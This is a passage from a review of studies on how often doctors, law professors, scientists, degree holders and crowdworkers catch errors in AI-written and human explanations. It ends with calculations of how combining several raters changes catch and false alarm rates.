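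The expert also flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did, even though a senior physician had approved every answer before it went out. The expert may have been better at spotting errors or may have applied a stricter standard. The evaluators' comments suggest that strictness played a part, because they sometimes counted missing information as an error. For example, one physician's answer did not mention that the blood pressure drug moxonidine can cause depression.

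With only one evaluator at each level, the study also can't separate the effect of training from that of personality or specialty. The beginner worked in toxicology, which deals with the effects of drugs, and this may explain the higher flag rate better than having three fewer years of experience. The three evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49).

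The blinding also largely failed. The evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers almost every time, probably in part because those answers were much longer. Anyone who expects a chatbot to be wrong will look harder for its mistakes. All three evaluators had also co-written the paper. Some of the chatbot's errors were so obvious that these possible biases don't matter. It described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Most physicians would catch either mistake, and so would a layperson who looked up the drug.

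Specialists can be more lenient raters than other doctors. In *When AI speaks like a specialist* (De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians scored answers to 25 common questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Each question had one answer written by ChatGPT-4 and one written by two specialists in the disease. Six of the raters had more than ten years' experience with these patients, and the other six were gastroenterologists and endoscopists who did not specialize in the disease. The specialist raters gave an average score of 4.32 out of 5 across both the human and chatbot answers, and the others gave 3.95.

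| Scale | Specialists | Other gastroenterologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.44 | 3.96 | 0.48 |
| Reliability | 4.05 | 3.40 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.50 | 4.21 | 0.29 |
| Actionability | 4.52 | 4.18 | 0.34 |

De Cristofaro and colleagues write in their discussion that the specialists were generally more critical, which contradicts these results.

The specialists may have given higher scores because the answers were good and only they knew enough to be sure. A physician who doesn't know whether a vaccine is safe with a particular bowel drug may give a correct answer a cautious 3. The differences fit this explanation, since they are largest for accuracy and reliability, which take the most specialized knowledge to judge.

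The results could also mean that the specialist raters overlooked the same mistakes as the writers, since specialists wrote half the answers and ChatGPT was instructed to reply as a specialist. Or the six specialists may simply have been generous raters. The study had no reference label that would help decide between these explanations, so its results do not show whether the specialists caught more errors or fewer.

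### How many planted errors doctors catch

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing reference labels by planting the errors themselves. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error, which could be a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or cause of infection. Most of the texts came from medical exam questions, and their errors were wrong answer options written into the patient's story. The rest were real hospital notes, where medical students created errors by replacing a medical term with a similar but incorrect one.

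Two doctors read 569 of the 925 texts in the test set and decided whether each contained an error. Ben Abacha and colleagues report catch rates for each type of error and the overall share of correct verdicts. The false alarm rates in the next table are calculated from these results. The doctors' figures are estimates that assume their texts had the same mix of errors as the whole test set.

| Rater | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
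|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 71% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 95% | 62% |

The doctors missed between a fifth and a third of the planted errors, even though they knew they were looking for errors and about half the texts contained one. The o1-preview model missed very few, but it also flagged most of the error-free texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms about as often as the first doctor and caught fewer errors. Both models are long out of date, so we can infer little from this comparison about how doctors would fare against current ones.

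The first doctor was better than the second at finding wrong diagnoses and wrong next steps. They caught about the same share of wrong drugs, 80% and 82%. The second doctor caught only 43% of wrong causes of infection, but the test set contained just 18 of those.

A doctor can flag a text for the wrong reason, and Ben Abacha and colleagues also recorded whether the doctors pointed to the right sentence. By the same estimate, each doctor did so in about 66% of the flawed texts, so the first doctor's advantage disappears when the doctors also have to locate the error.

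In one text, a woman with anaemia, heartburn and a feeling of a lump in her throat has a stool test for hidden blood. According to the reference label, the physician should have referred her for an endoscopy. The first doctor flagged the text for a different reason, that the woman had no follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy. This still counts as catching the error if only the verdict is scored. The second doctor did not flag the text.

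These rates may not apply to AI explanations. Each error in the hospital notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could notice the inconsistency. When a model gives a wrong diagnosis, the rest of its explanation usually supports the error.

### Plausible reasoning behind wrong answers

Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people with medical training can find the errors in GPT-4's explanations for wrong answers. GPT-4 answered 5,072 questions from the United States medical licensing examination, explaining each choice, and got 919 wrong. Roy and colleagues recruited 44 annotators through Prolific, most of them with a graduate degree in medicine, health or biomedical science. Three annotators reviewed each of 300 wrong answers. They saw the correct option and marked the passages where GPT-4 had gone wrong.

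The annotators could also label an answer "reasonable", meaning its explanation contained no false facts or flawed reasoning. Roy and colleagues report that they gave this label to a "substantial portion" of the answers, although they knew every answer was wrong. Some of these labels may be fair, since an exam question can be ambiguous or its answer key wrong. Annotators with a degree in biomedical science may also never have practised medicine. Still, raters who can't find an error when shown the correct answer are unlikely to find it without that help.

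When the annotators did find a fault, it was usually in the reasoning. One question described a man with gout and a kidney stone visible on a CT scan but not on an X-ray. GPT-4 correctly stated that gout often goes with uric acid stones, that these stones may not appear on an X-ray and that patients who have them often have acidic urine. It then rejected the option of acidic urine and favoured a different kind of stone. Each fact was correct on its own, so a rater could catch the error only by seeing that together they pointed to acidic urine.

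The annotators had about five minutes per answer. Many of these explanations ran to more than 250 words and discussed five options, so lack of time may explain some of the misses.

### A closer second reading

Doctors also miss errors that need no medical knowledge to find. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three doctors short explanations, written by GPT-3.5, of why a patient's complaints fitted a diagnosis. The doctors had 40, 9 and 28 years of experience and did not know where the explanations came from. They judged an explanation only if they accepted the diagnosis, and all three accepted it in 388 cases.

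The three doctors flagged 77, 26 and 35 of those explanations as containing errors, but rarely the same ones. At least one doctor flagged 115 explanations (30%), two or more flagged 20 (5%), and all three flagged only three. Umerenkov and colleagues reviewed the cases and found that a lone doctor had often raised a valid concern that the other two had missed. If all 115 explanations did contain an error, the doctors caught at most 67%, 23% and 30% of the flawed explanations. Umerenkov and colleagues think the true share of flawed explanations is between 5% and 30%, so the doctors may have caught a larger share of them.

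One of the researchers, who had medical expertise and seven years of experience, then closely read 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged. Some came from a second round, in which another AI model made the diagnoses. The researcher found 80 errors, while the doctors had named 60 in their comments.

| Error | Doctors | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invented link between a symptom and a condition | 30 | 23 |
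| Invented symptom | 12 | 24 |
| Vague or unclear argument | 11 | 21 |
| Disagreement with the diagnosis | 6 | 11 |
| Refusal to explain | 1 | 1 |

When a researcher slowly reread the explanations that doctors had flagged as flawed, the number of invented symptoms found doubled. Anyone can catch an invented symptom by comparing the explanation with the list of complaints, so the doctors probably missed these because they read quickly. Umerenkov and colleagues attribute the extra errors found to the researcher's slower reading and familiarity with the mistakes language models tend to make. The researcher may also have made mistakes, and counted fewer invented links than the doctors had. Because the researcher reread only flagged explanations, the exercise does not show how many flawed ones the doctors passed.

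The explanations also made the doctors more willing to accept a diagnosis. All three doctors saw about 480 cases first with an explanation and later without one. They accepted 38, 39 and 48 diagnoses only with an explanation, and 11, 17 and 7 only without one. Most of those changes may have been correct, since the patients' own doctors had made the diagnoses. But the case for expert raters depends on experts resisting persuasion, and these doctors did not ignore plausible text. The order may have contributed, because the version with the explanation always came first.

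*The Effect of Using a Large Language Model to Respond to Patient Messages* (Shan Chen, Marco Guevara and others, 2024) examined physicians who edited AI drafts. According to Ben Abacha and colleagues, the physicians' edited replies resembled the model's own drafts, which suggests that doctors, too, may adopt the model's assessment. A small number of the drafts could have led to severe harm or death if sent unedited. The resemblance alone does not show how many errors the doctors left in. Researchers could measure that directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many remain after doctors edit them.

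### Designs and results compared

| Study | Design | Raters | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Blind ratings of GPT-3 and doctors' answers | 96 laypeople in the second experiment | Verdicts of four physicians | Catch rate 13%, false alarm rate 5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Ratings of GPT-4 and physicians' replies to cancer patients | 20 patients | Verdicts of three oncologists | On decisions, false alarm rate of at least 48% if distrust counts as a flag |
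| Munnee and colleagues | Health workers' answers with and without ChatGPT | 4 clinicians, 8 laywomen | None | Both panels favoured the aided answers |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Search for errors in 70 ChatGPT and 70 physicians' answers | 3 physicians, one per level of experience | None | Flag rates of 46%, 33% and 56% on ChatGPT's answers |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | Blind scores for ChatGPT-4 and specialists' answers | 6 specialists, 6 other gastroenterologists | None | Specialists gave higher scores, 4.32 against 3.95 |
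| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Search for planted errors in clinical texts | 2 doctors | The planted errors | Catch rates of about 81% and 71% |
| Roy and colleagues | Search for the fault in 300 wrong GPT-4 answers | 44 annotators, mostly with health or biomedical degrees | Exam answer key | A "substantial portion" labelled reasonable |
| Umerenkov and colleagues | Search for errors in GPT-3.5 explanations, then a second reading of 40 | 3 doctors, then 1 researcher | None | 30% flagged by at least one doctor, 5% by two or more; 80 errors on second reading against 60 |

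## Which errors lawyers, scientists and generalists catch in legal and technical explanations

The doctors who searched clinical texts for planted errors were looking for definite mistakes. Flaws in a legal explanation are harder to define, because two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both argue well. Scientific questions more often have a right answer, but sometimes only a few specialists know enough to recognize it.

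### Law professors and contract law

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools for *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026). The professors all teach contract law from the same casebook. They wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of them. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and tries to withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway there. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

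The professors then compared two answers at a time, without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. Each judged about 150 to 200 pairs, for a total of 2,918. They could also flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning.

| Who wrote the answer | Share of human-AI comparisons won | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
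| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors | 24.7% | 12.1% |

Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Colleagues flagged 1% of one professor's answers and 40% of another's.

The last column shows flag rates rather than catch rates, because Salinas and colleagues had no reference label. A professor might also flag a legally correct answer for being confusing or too brief. Salinas and colleagues could have checked for errors on many of the 40 questions, since the professors had marked 24 as having a clear answer.

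The instructions asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research or long thought if they could. Their 12% flag rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a professor with time to think would mislead a student. It does show that using one expert's quick answer as a reference label is risky, because a colleague would consider about one in eight such answers harmful.

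They also judged quickly. In trial runs a comparison took about 45 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers. In that time a professor can spot an error in a rule they teach every year, but can't look up a case.

An answer might win because it is polished rather than because its legal content is better. Salinas and colleagues therefore measured seven features of each answer's wording, including its length, readability, confident tone and legal references, and estimated how often the AI answers would have won if only these features mattered. They estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 65% of the time. Answers that were easier to read, or that contained more questions for the student, tended to lose.

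The AI answers won more often than their wording predicted. Salinas and colleagues think better content is a plausible reason. Their seven measures may also have missed some of what makes writing persuasive, such as a smooth order of argument.

Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because pairs of judges agreed more often than a minimum calculated from the votes for the AI answer. But this minimum is the lowest agreement that is arithmetically possible with those votes, so the professors could not have fallen below it even if they had no standard in common. Chance is a fairer comparison. Two judges who each picked the AI answer 76% of the time, whatever it contained, would agree as follows:

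chance agreement = (0.76 × 0.76) + (0.24 × 0.24) ≈ 0.64

The professors agreed on about 65% of pairs for hypothetical cases and points of doctrine, 68% for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77% for policy questions, which seldom have one right answer. By this rough calculation, their agreement was clearly above chance only on policy. If legal mistakes had decided most comparisons, agreement should have been highest on doctrine and statutes. A further analysis by Salinas and colleagues, based on correlations between judges, supports the idea of a shared standard.

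Professors whose own answers won more often were not noticeably more likely to prefer a colleague's answer to the AI's, or noticeably better at identifying the colleagues whom other judges rated highly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. Salinas and colleagues later had an LLM judge compare the professors' answers with those from newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.4, and every model beat the professors on average.

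No laypeople took part, so the study does not show whether students or clients would have flagged the same answers as the professors. A misstated rule about revoking an offer may look just as convincing to them as the correct one.

### Crowdworkers and answers with planted errors

An older experiment compared two groups of raters on the same answers, though not on law. Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Some answers were correct, some had one minor factual error, some had about three minor or three major ones, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. The answers came in long versions of about 100 words and short versions of about 50.

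The raters were 377 crowdworkers in the United States and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts. These 20 were generalists who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions.

Raters picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every kind of answer starts with 1,000 points, gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses. Beating a higher-rated opponent earns more. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated answer should win, if a tie counts as half a win:

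expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A difference of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a difference of 400 points to 91%.

When Wu and Aji asked the crowdworkers to judge accuracy alone, short correct answers got 963 points and short answers with several major errors got 955. With this 8-point difference, the correct answer should win about 51% of the time.

The ratings for overall quality show what influenced the crowdworkers more.

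| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor error, long | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several major errors, long | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one. The degree holders preferred the short correct answer, which by their ratings should win about 69% of the time. But they too favored length over accuracy when the long answer had only one minor error, rating it 108 points above a short correct one.

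Readers needed no training to find many of the major errors. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A crowdworker who accepted that advice was probably not reading carefully. The crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, whereas the degree holders took about two minutes per comparison.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about attention than about expertise, and a developer might improve crowd ratings considerably by getting the same people to read more slowly. The degree holders judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are also less certain.

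### The reasons experts and crowdworkers give

Xu and colleagues chose experts with more relevant knowledge. Each of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. The experts compared answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. In some pairs, GPT-3 had written one answer and a Reddit user the other. In the rest, Reddit users had written both, and readers had given one answer more votes.

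| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3's answer | Preferred the more popular human answer | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 77% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 80% | 0.65 |

The legal expert chose GPT-3's answer in nine of ten cases, which resembles the result from the law professors. However, this was one person making ten choices, and the other answers came from Reddit users, so the result is uninformative, as is the computing expert's six out of ten.

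The history experts agreed with one another most and were the only ones who clearly preferred human answers. History had the longest and most complex questions, and its human answers averaged 356 words, much longer than in the other fields. The experts may have been rewarding deeper knowledge or just more detail.

In their written comments, experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times in 50, and crowdworkers 6 times. The crowdworkers were much more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Noticing that something is missing takes more knowledge of the subject than noticing that an answer is short.

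One question asked why men go bald on top and not at the sides. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave a hormonal and an environmental cause, while the Reddit user offered a single theory. The expert also noted that both answers left out genetics, which a reader with only the two answers could not have known. GPT-3's environmental cause was that the sides of the head get less sun. This seems doubtful, but the expert gave it credit despite knowing the subject.

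The experts' comments were also about three times as long as the crowdworkers', but Xu and colleagues required a paragraph from each expert and let the crowdworkers write as little as they liked. Longer comments naturally mention more reasons, so some of the gap in completeness may come from the instructions.

### How closely an expert's field must match the question

Xu and colleagues let someone with a biology degree judge any biology question. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined whether such a broad match between rater and question is good enough. They hired five experts, four with a doctorate and one with a master's degree. Four of the five were computer scientists, and the other was a mathematician who had previously rated texts on computer science. The experts judged long reports, with citations to published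 papers, that AI systems had written to answer computer science research questions.

Hwang and colleagues assigned the questions in three ways.

| | Random | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Assigned regardless of specialty | Chosen by the expert as within or near their field | Written by the expert on a topic they knew intimately |
| Experts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of questions | 200 | 20 | 25 |
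| Pairs of reports compared | 600 | 60 | 75 |

In the random setting, two experts ranked the same three reports on each question and agreed on 55% of the resulting pairs. Raters who chose at random between the first report, the second report and a tie would agree on a third of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from ties, because Hwang and colleagues counted a tie from one expert and a preference from the other as disagreement. They write that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. This can't be right as described, since half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it to only 77.5%.

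The experts could tell a good report from a poor one more reliably than they could choose between two good ones. Agreement was 73% when they compared the best system with the worst, and 55% when they compared the two best.

Some of the random questions must have been far from an expert's own research, which may have lowered agreement further. Only one expert rated each question in the other two settings, so Hwang and colleagues could not measure whether two specialists would agree more often on a question that both knew well.

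In the near-expert and deep-expert settings, the experts marked irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the subject, and checked five to eight central claims against the cited sources. An LLM judge scored the same reports. The table below shows how often the experts and the LLM judge favoured the same report or both called a tie.

| Judgment | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|
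| Better report overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the subject | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations relevant to their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims fully supported by citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. They suggest that people who know a literature intimately have more specific expectations about how much evidence a claim needs. This explanation is plausible, but the samples are small. The LLM judge agreed with near-experts on the better report in 39 of 60 comparisons and with deep experts in 43 of 75, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The two settings also used different questions, and Hwang and colleagues had to replace one of the AI systems.

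A follow-up gives clearer evidence that the match matters. Hwang and colleagues took reports on which the experts and the LLM judge had disagreed most and showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance was disputed, with the model's reasoning where available. For each passage, the expert could keep the original judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective and accept the model's view as reasonable.

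In both settings, the experts kept their own judgment only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's judgment more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This contrast between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 decisions as independent even though only five people made them.

The near-experts may have been right to switch. Nobody had established which passages were relevant, and the model's reasons may have included a connection they had overlooked. But a developer who hires experts to check a model needs their independent opinion. A near-expert who reads a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer is in a similar position, because the explanation also presents the model's reasons.

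A degree in the general field may not be a close enough match for judging what belongs in an answer. The same may be true in medicine, where bowel specialists scored answers about their own disease differently from other gastroenterologists. Hwang and colleagues recommend having experts write their own questions when the evaluation requires deep knowledge. This guarantees a close match, but specialists' questions may be quite unlike those of ordinary users. They think near-experts may be the better choice for predicting how a general reader will judge a report.

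Matching raters to topics by specialty probably matters less when raters can see the evidence. In another follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing, not hand-picked by specialty, received 80 claims with excerpts from the cited papers and could skip any claim outside their expertise. They agreed with the LLM judge 69% of the time on whether the excerpts fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the researcher was stricter, finding the support incomplete when the LLM judge accepted it. The study had no reference label to show how often the researchers were right.

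### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center ask an AI system about papers the scientists had written and therefore knew unusually well. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now outdated model that could run on local computers.

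Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their papers and commented on the answers. The team used these comments to list 20 kinds of error in seven groups, such as incorrect answers, invented content, omissions and misread questions.

The scientists and a model developer had first labelled the errors separately. Of their 49 labels, 20 appeared in both sets, 15 only in the scientists' and 14 only in the developer's. In one case, the system described the testing of a microphone array but left out the main early test. The scientist labelled this as incomplete and as a chronological error, while the developer recorded only that information was missing. The developer was labelling the scientist's written comments, so this example shows how two people classified a known error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues present the chronological error as one that the developer missed, but the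 example does not show whether the developer would have found it alone.

Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the list. Each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first read the answers and commented freely, then went through a 34-question checklist based on the list. The table shows how many scientists pointed out each kind of error at each stage.

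| Kind of error | Free reading | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The low numbers in the last column probably mean that the scientists had already mentioned those errors. For invented citations, the table shows eight scientists but the text names only five.

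All ten scientists noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted their work. But only one set out to check the citations, and another happened to notice a mistake because it was in the scientist's own name. The scientists apparently concentrated on what only they could judge and overlooked the citations. A generalist could find a false journal title or author by looking up the paper.

The checklist may not be the only reason raters found more errors with it. They always used it second, and a slower second reading also uncovered more errors in the explanations that Umerenkov and colleagues examined. The scientists found the checklist tiring, so a developer might save their time by giving the citation checks to someone else.

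Catching other errors did require knowledge of the field. In one of the team's own questions, the system took "BVI noise" to mean "Boundary Value Problem" when the paper was about blade-vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise. It then built a consistent explanation on the wrong term. Another answer stated that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction and that the others are separate processes. A generalist would probably have thought the longer list made the answer more complete.

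The same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received a description of their properties and uses. Most of the statements were true, but none answered the question. Any careful reader could notice that, even without having heard of diffraction.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not include generalists or count all the errors in the answers, so they do not report what share of errors either group catches. Their examples suggest that generalists could find some errors that authors overlook, but would miss many that depend on a term's meaning or on which point in a paper matters most.

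### Code and equations

Raters can miss errors in technical explanations, even though they look easier to check than legal ones because someone can run a program or recalculate an equation. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, student programmers ran the code and still approved many faulty programs. A program can also give the right output while the accompanying text misstates why it works or when it will fail.

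The prose around an equation can distract from an error in it. In one answer that Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe, the system explained a paper's method in broadly accurate words but wrote pₓ where the paper had pₐ(x, t). Someone who followed only the words would have approved the answer, although the equation was useless for repeating the calculation. In another answer, the system reported differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, while the reference gave a range of 1% to 14%.

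A generalist who has the paper could catch both mistakes by comparing symbols and numbers, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could do some of this checking. Only one of their ten scientists mentioned a notation error during free reading. The researchers do not report how many answers contained such an error, so the scientists may have missed very few.

A rater looking for a false step in a new proof has no original to compare it with, so the rater has to follow the argument and know whether each step is valid. A generalist who can check every symbol against a paper may be unable to do either.

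## Whether more raters or better sources can replace expertise

A developer who can't hire enough experts might ask several generalists to rate each explanation, or give each generalist a source to check it against. Extra raters also cost money, and they help only if they notice errors the first rater missed.

### The arithmetic of combining raters

Suppose five raters judge an explanation and each is right 62% of the time. Suppose also that they err independently, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the others. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, five ways to pick the four, and one way for all five to be right:

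10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.72

The majority of five is therefore right about 72% of the time. A developer would need about 27 such raters to reach 90%.

Voting helps only when each rater is right more than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right only 41% of the time. Many raters catch fewer than half of subtle errors, even if they judge most explanations correctly. In the invented case of 1,000 explanations, the generalist gives the right verdict on 76% of them but catches only 20% of the 200 flawed ones. If five such generalists vote, a majority flags a given flaw only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for one generalist working alone.

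The developer could instead reject every explanation that at least one of the five generalists flags. All five miss a flaw 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so this rule catches 67% of flaws. But each generalist also wrongly flags 10% of sound explanations. All five pass a sound explanation only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the rule rejects 41% of sound explanations.

| Who rejects an explanation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flawed share of those passed |
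|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Any one of five generalists | 67% | 41% | 12% |
| At least two of five | 26% | 8% | 17% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| One expert | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring two flags gives better catch and false alarm rates than using one generalist, but the results are still far from the expert's. About 25 generalists would come close. If the developer rejected anything flagged by at least five of the 25, they would catch 58% of flaws with a 10% false alarm rate.

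Rejecting every explanation that gets even one flag may suit a developer choosing explanations for training, because a model can write replacements for any sound ones that are rejected. But it would be a bad way to measure a model's error rate. In the hypothetical example, it would mark 46% of the explanations as flawed when only 20% are.

### When raters share a misconception

These figures assume independent errors, and real crowds usually do worse. Suppose the raters who average 62% are right 80% of the time on 70% of explanations, but only 20% of the time on the other 30%, where a common belief is wrong. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time instead of 72%. A crowd of thousands would be right only 70% of the time, because its majority would choose the common belief whenever that belief is wrong.

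Lowering the number of flags needed to reject an explanation can't solve this problem either. Suppose half of the flaws rest on a misconception that every generalist shares, and each generalist catches 40% of the others. Each still catches 20% overall, but if a single flag from any of five generalists is enough for rejection, together they catch 46% of flaws instead of 67%. Adding more generalists could never raise that above half.

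Even physicians can overlook such an error. One chatbot answer that Cecil and Freedman collected listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as bowel diseases that can cause greasy stools. The reviewing physician saw no error until reading a comment that ulcerative colitis typically doesn't cause them. Ulcerative colitis affects the colon, and the body absorbs fat earlier in the gut. The physician then wrote, "I was initially wrong." Most laypeople who have heard of the two diseases think of them as forms of the same illness, so a fifth lay rater would probably pass the answer for the same reason as the first four.

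### Crowds on language and medical images

The best-known evidence for crowds dates from 2008. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues compared expert labels with those of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks, which they chose because non-experts could learn them easily.

In one task, people rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. The average of four workers' ratings matched a panel of experts about as well as a single expert's ratings did. The number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten fell just short of one expert on fear.

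In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the expert label only once, when workers correctly voted nine to one that an Egyptian president was not the head of a company.

An ordinary reader of English has the knowledge these tasks require, so medical images are a harder test. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020), Rinner, Kittler and colleagues had people choose one of seven diagnoses for magnified photographs of skin lesions. The researchers then simulated groups by drawing votes at random for each image and taking the most popular diagnosis.

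| | Correct diagnosis | Malignant lesions caught | False alarm rate for malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonexpert | 58.6% | 73% | 23% |
| Eight nonexperts | 68.5% | 77% | 20% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74% | 14% |

Rinner and colleagues found that eight nonexperts matched one expert on the diagnosis, though they raised more false alarms about cancer. Most of these nonexperts were doctors. About 86% of the people who registered were dermatologists, dermatology trainees or general practitioners, and the researchers counted as experts only those with more than ten years' experience of such images. The result supports combining the diagnoses of less experienced doctors, but provides little evidence about laypeople.

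The simulation also shows that real raters' errors are far from independent. If each nonexpert had a 58.6% chance of being right on every image, and the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other six diagnoses, the most popular diagnosis among eight independent votes would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 68.5% in the simulation. The simulation could draw the same person's vote twice, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from images that misled most of the people who saw them.

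In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), anyone with an iPhone or iPad could use an app to label short lung ultrasound clips and compete for small cash prizes. Users decided whether each clip showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate congestion in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. Six specialists labelled the same 198 test clips, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

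| Reference label | Clips | Crowd correct | Average specialist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The crowd's small overall lead could be due to chance. However, the comparison favored the specialists, because each one's own vote had helped decide the reference label. When Duggan and colleagues compared each specialist with only the other five, the average specialist's score fell to 80.8% while the crowd's stayed at 87.4%, a clear advantage for the crowd.

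Most of the crowd's advantage came from clips with nothing to find. The crowd did worse than the average specialist on separate B-lines, which are subtler, though with only 36 clips this difference could be due to chance. Majority voting would be expected to produce this pattern, because it discards anything only one person reports, whether that is a false alarm or a correct finding.

Experts also gave the crowd a lot of help. Users saw the correct label after each of the 195 clips that the specialists had labelled for training. Duggan and colleagues counted a vote only if the user had been right on at least 80% of recent clips with known labels. Only 114 of 426 users ever met that standard, and 53% of them reported medical experience. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the app.

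### How labelling an image differs from judging an explanation

Someone who labels thousands of lung clips looks for the same streaks every time, so feedback on one clip helps with the next. An explanation of cystic fibrosis and one of a tick-borne disease may have no facts in common, so feedback on one doesn't help a rater find mistakes in the other. The labeller also chooses from a short list, while the rater has to notice which of many claims is false or what is missing.

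People can also judge an image at a glance. Rinner and colleagues' raters took less than five seconds on average, and their faster answers were more often right than their slower ones, probably because they hesitated over hard images. Slower reading seems to help with explanations. In one case, a researcher who read closely found invented symptoms that three doctors had missed.

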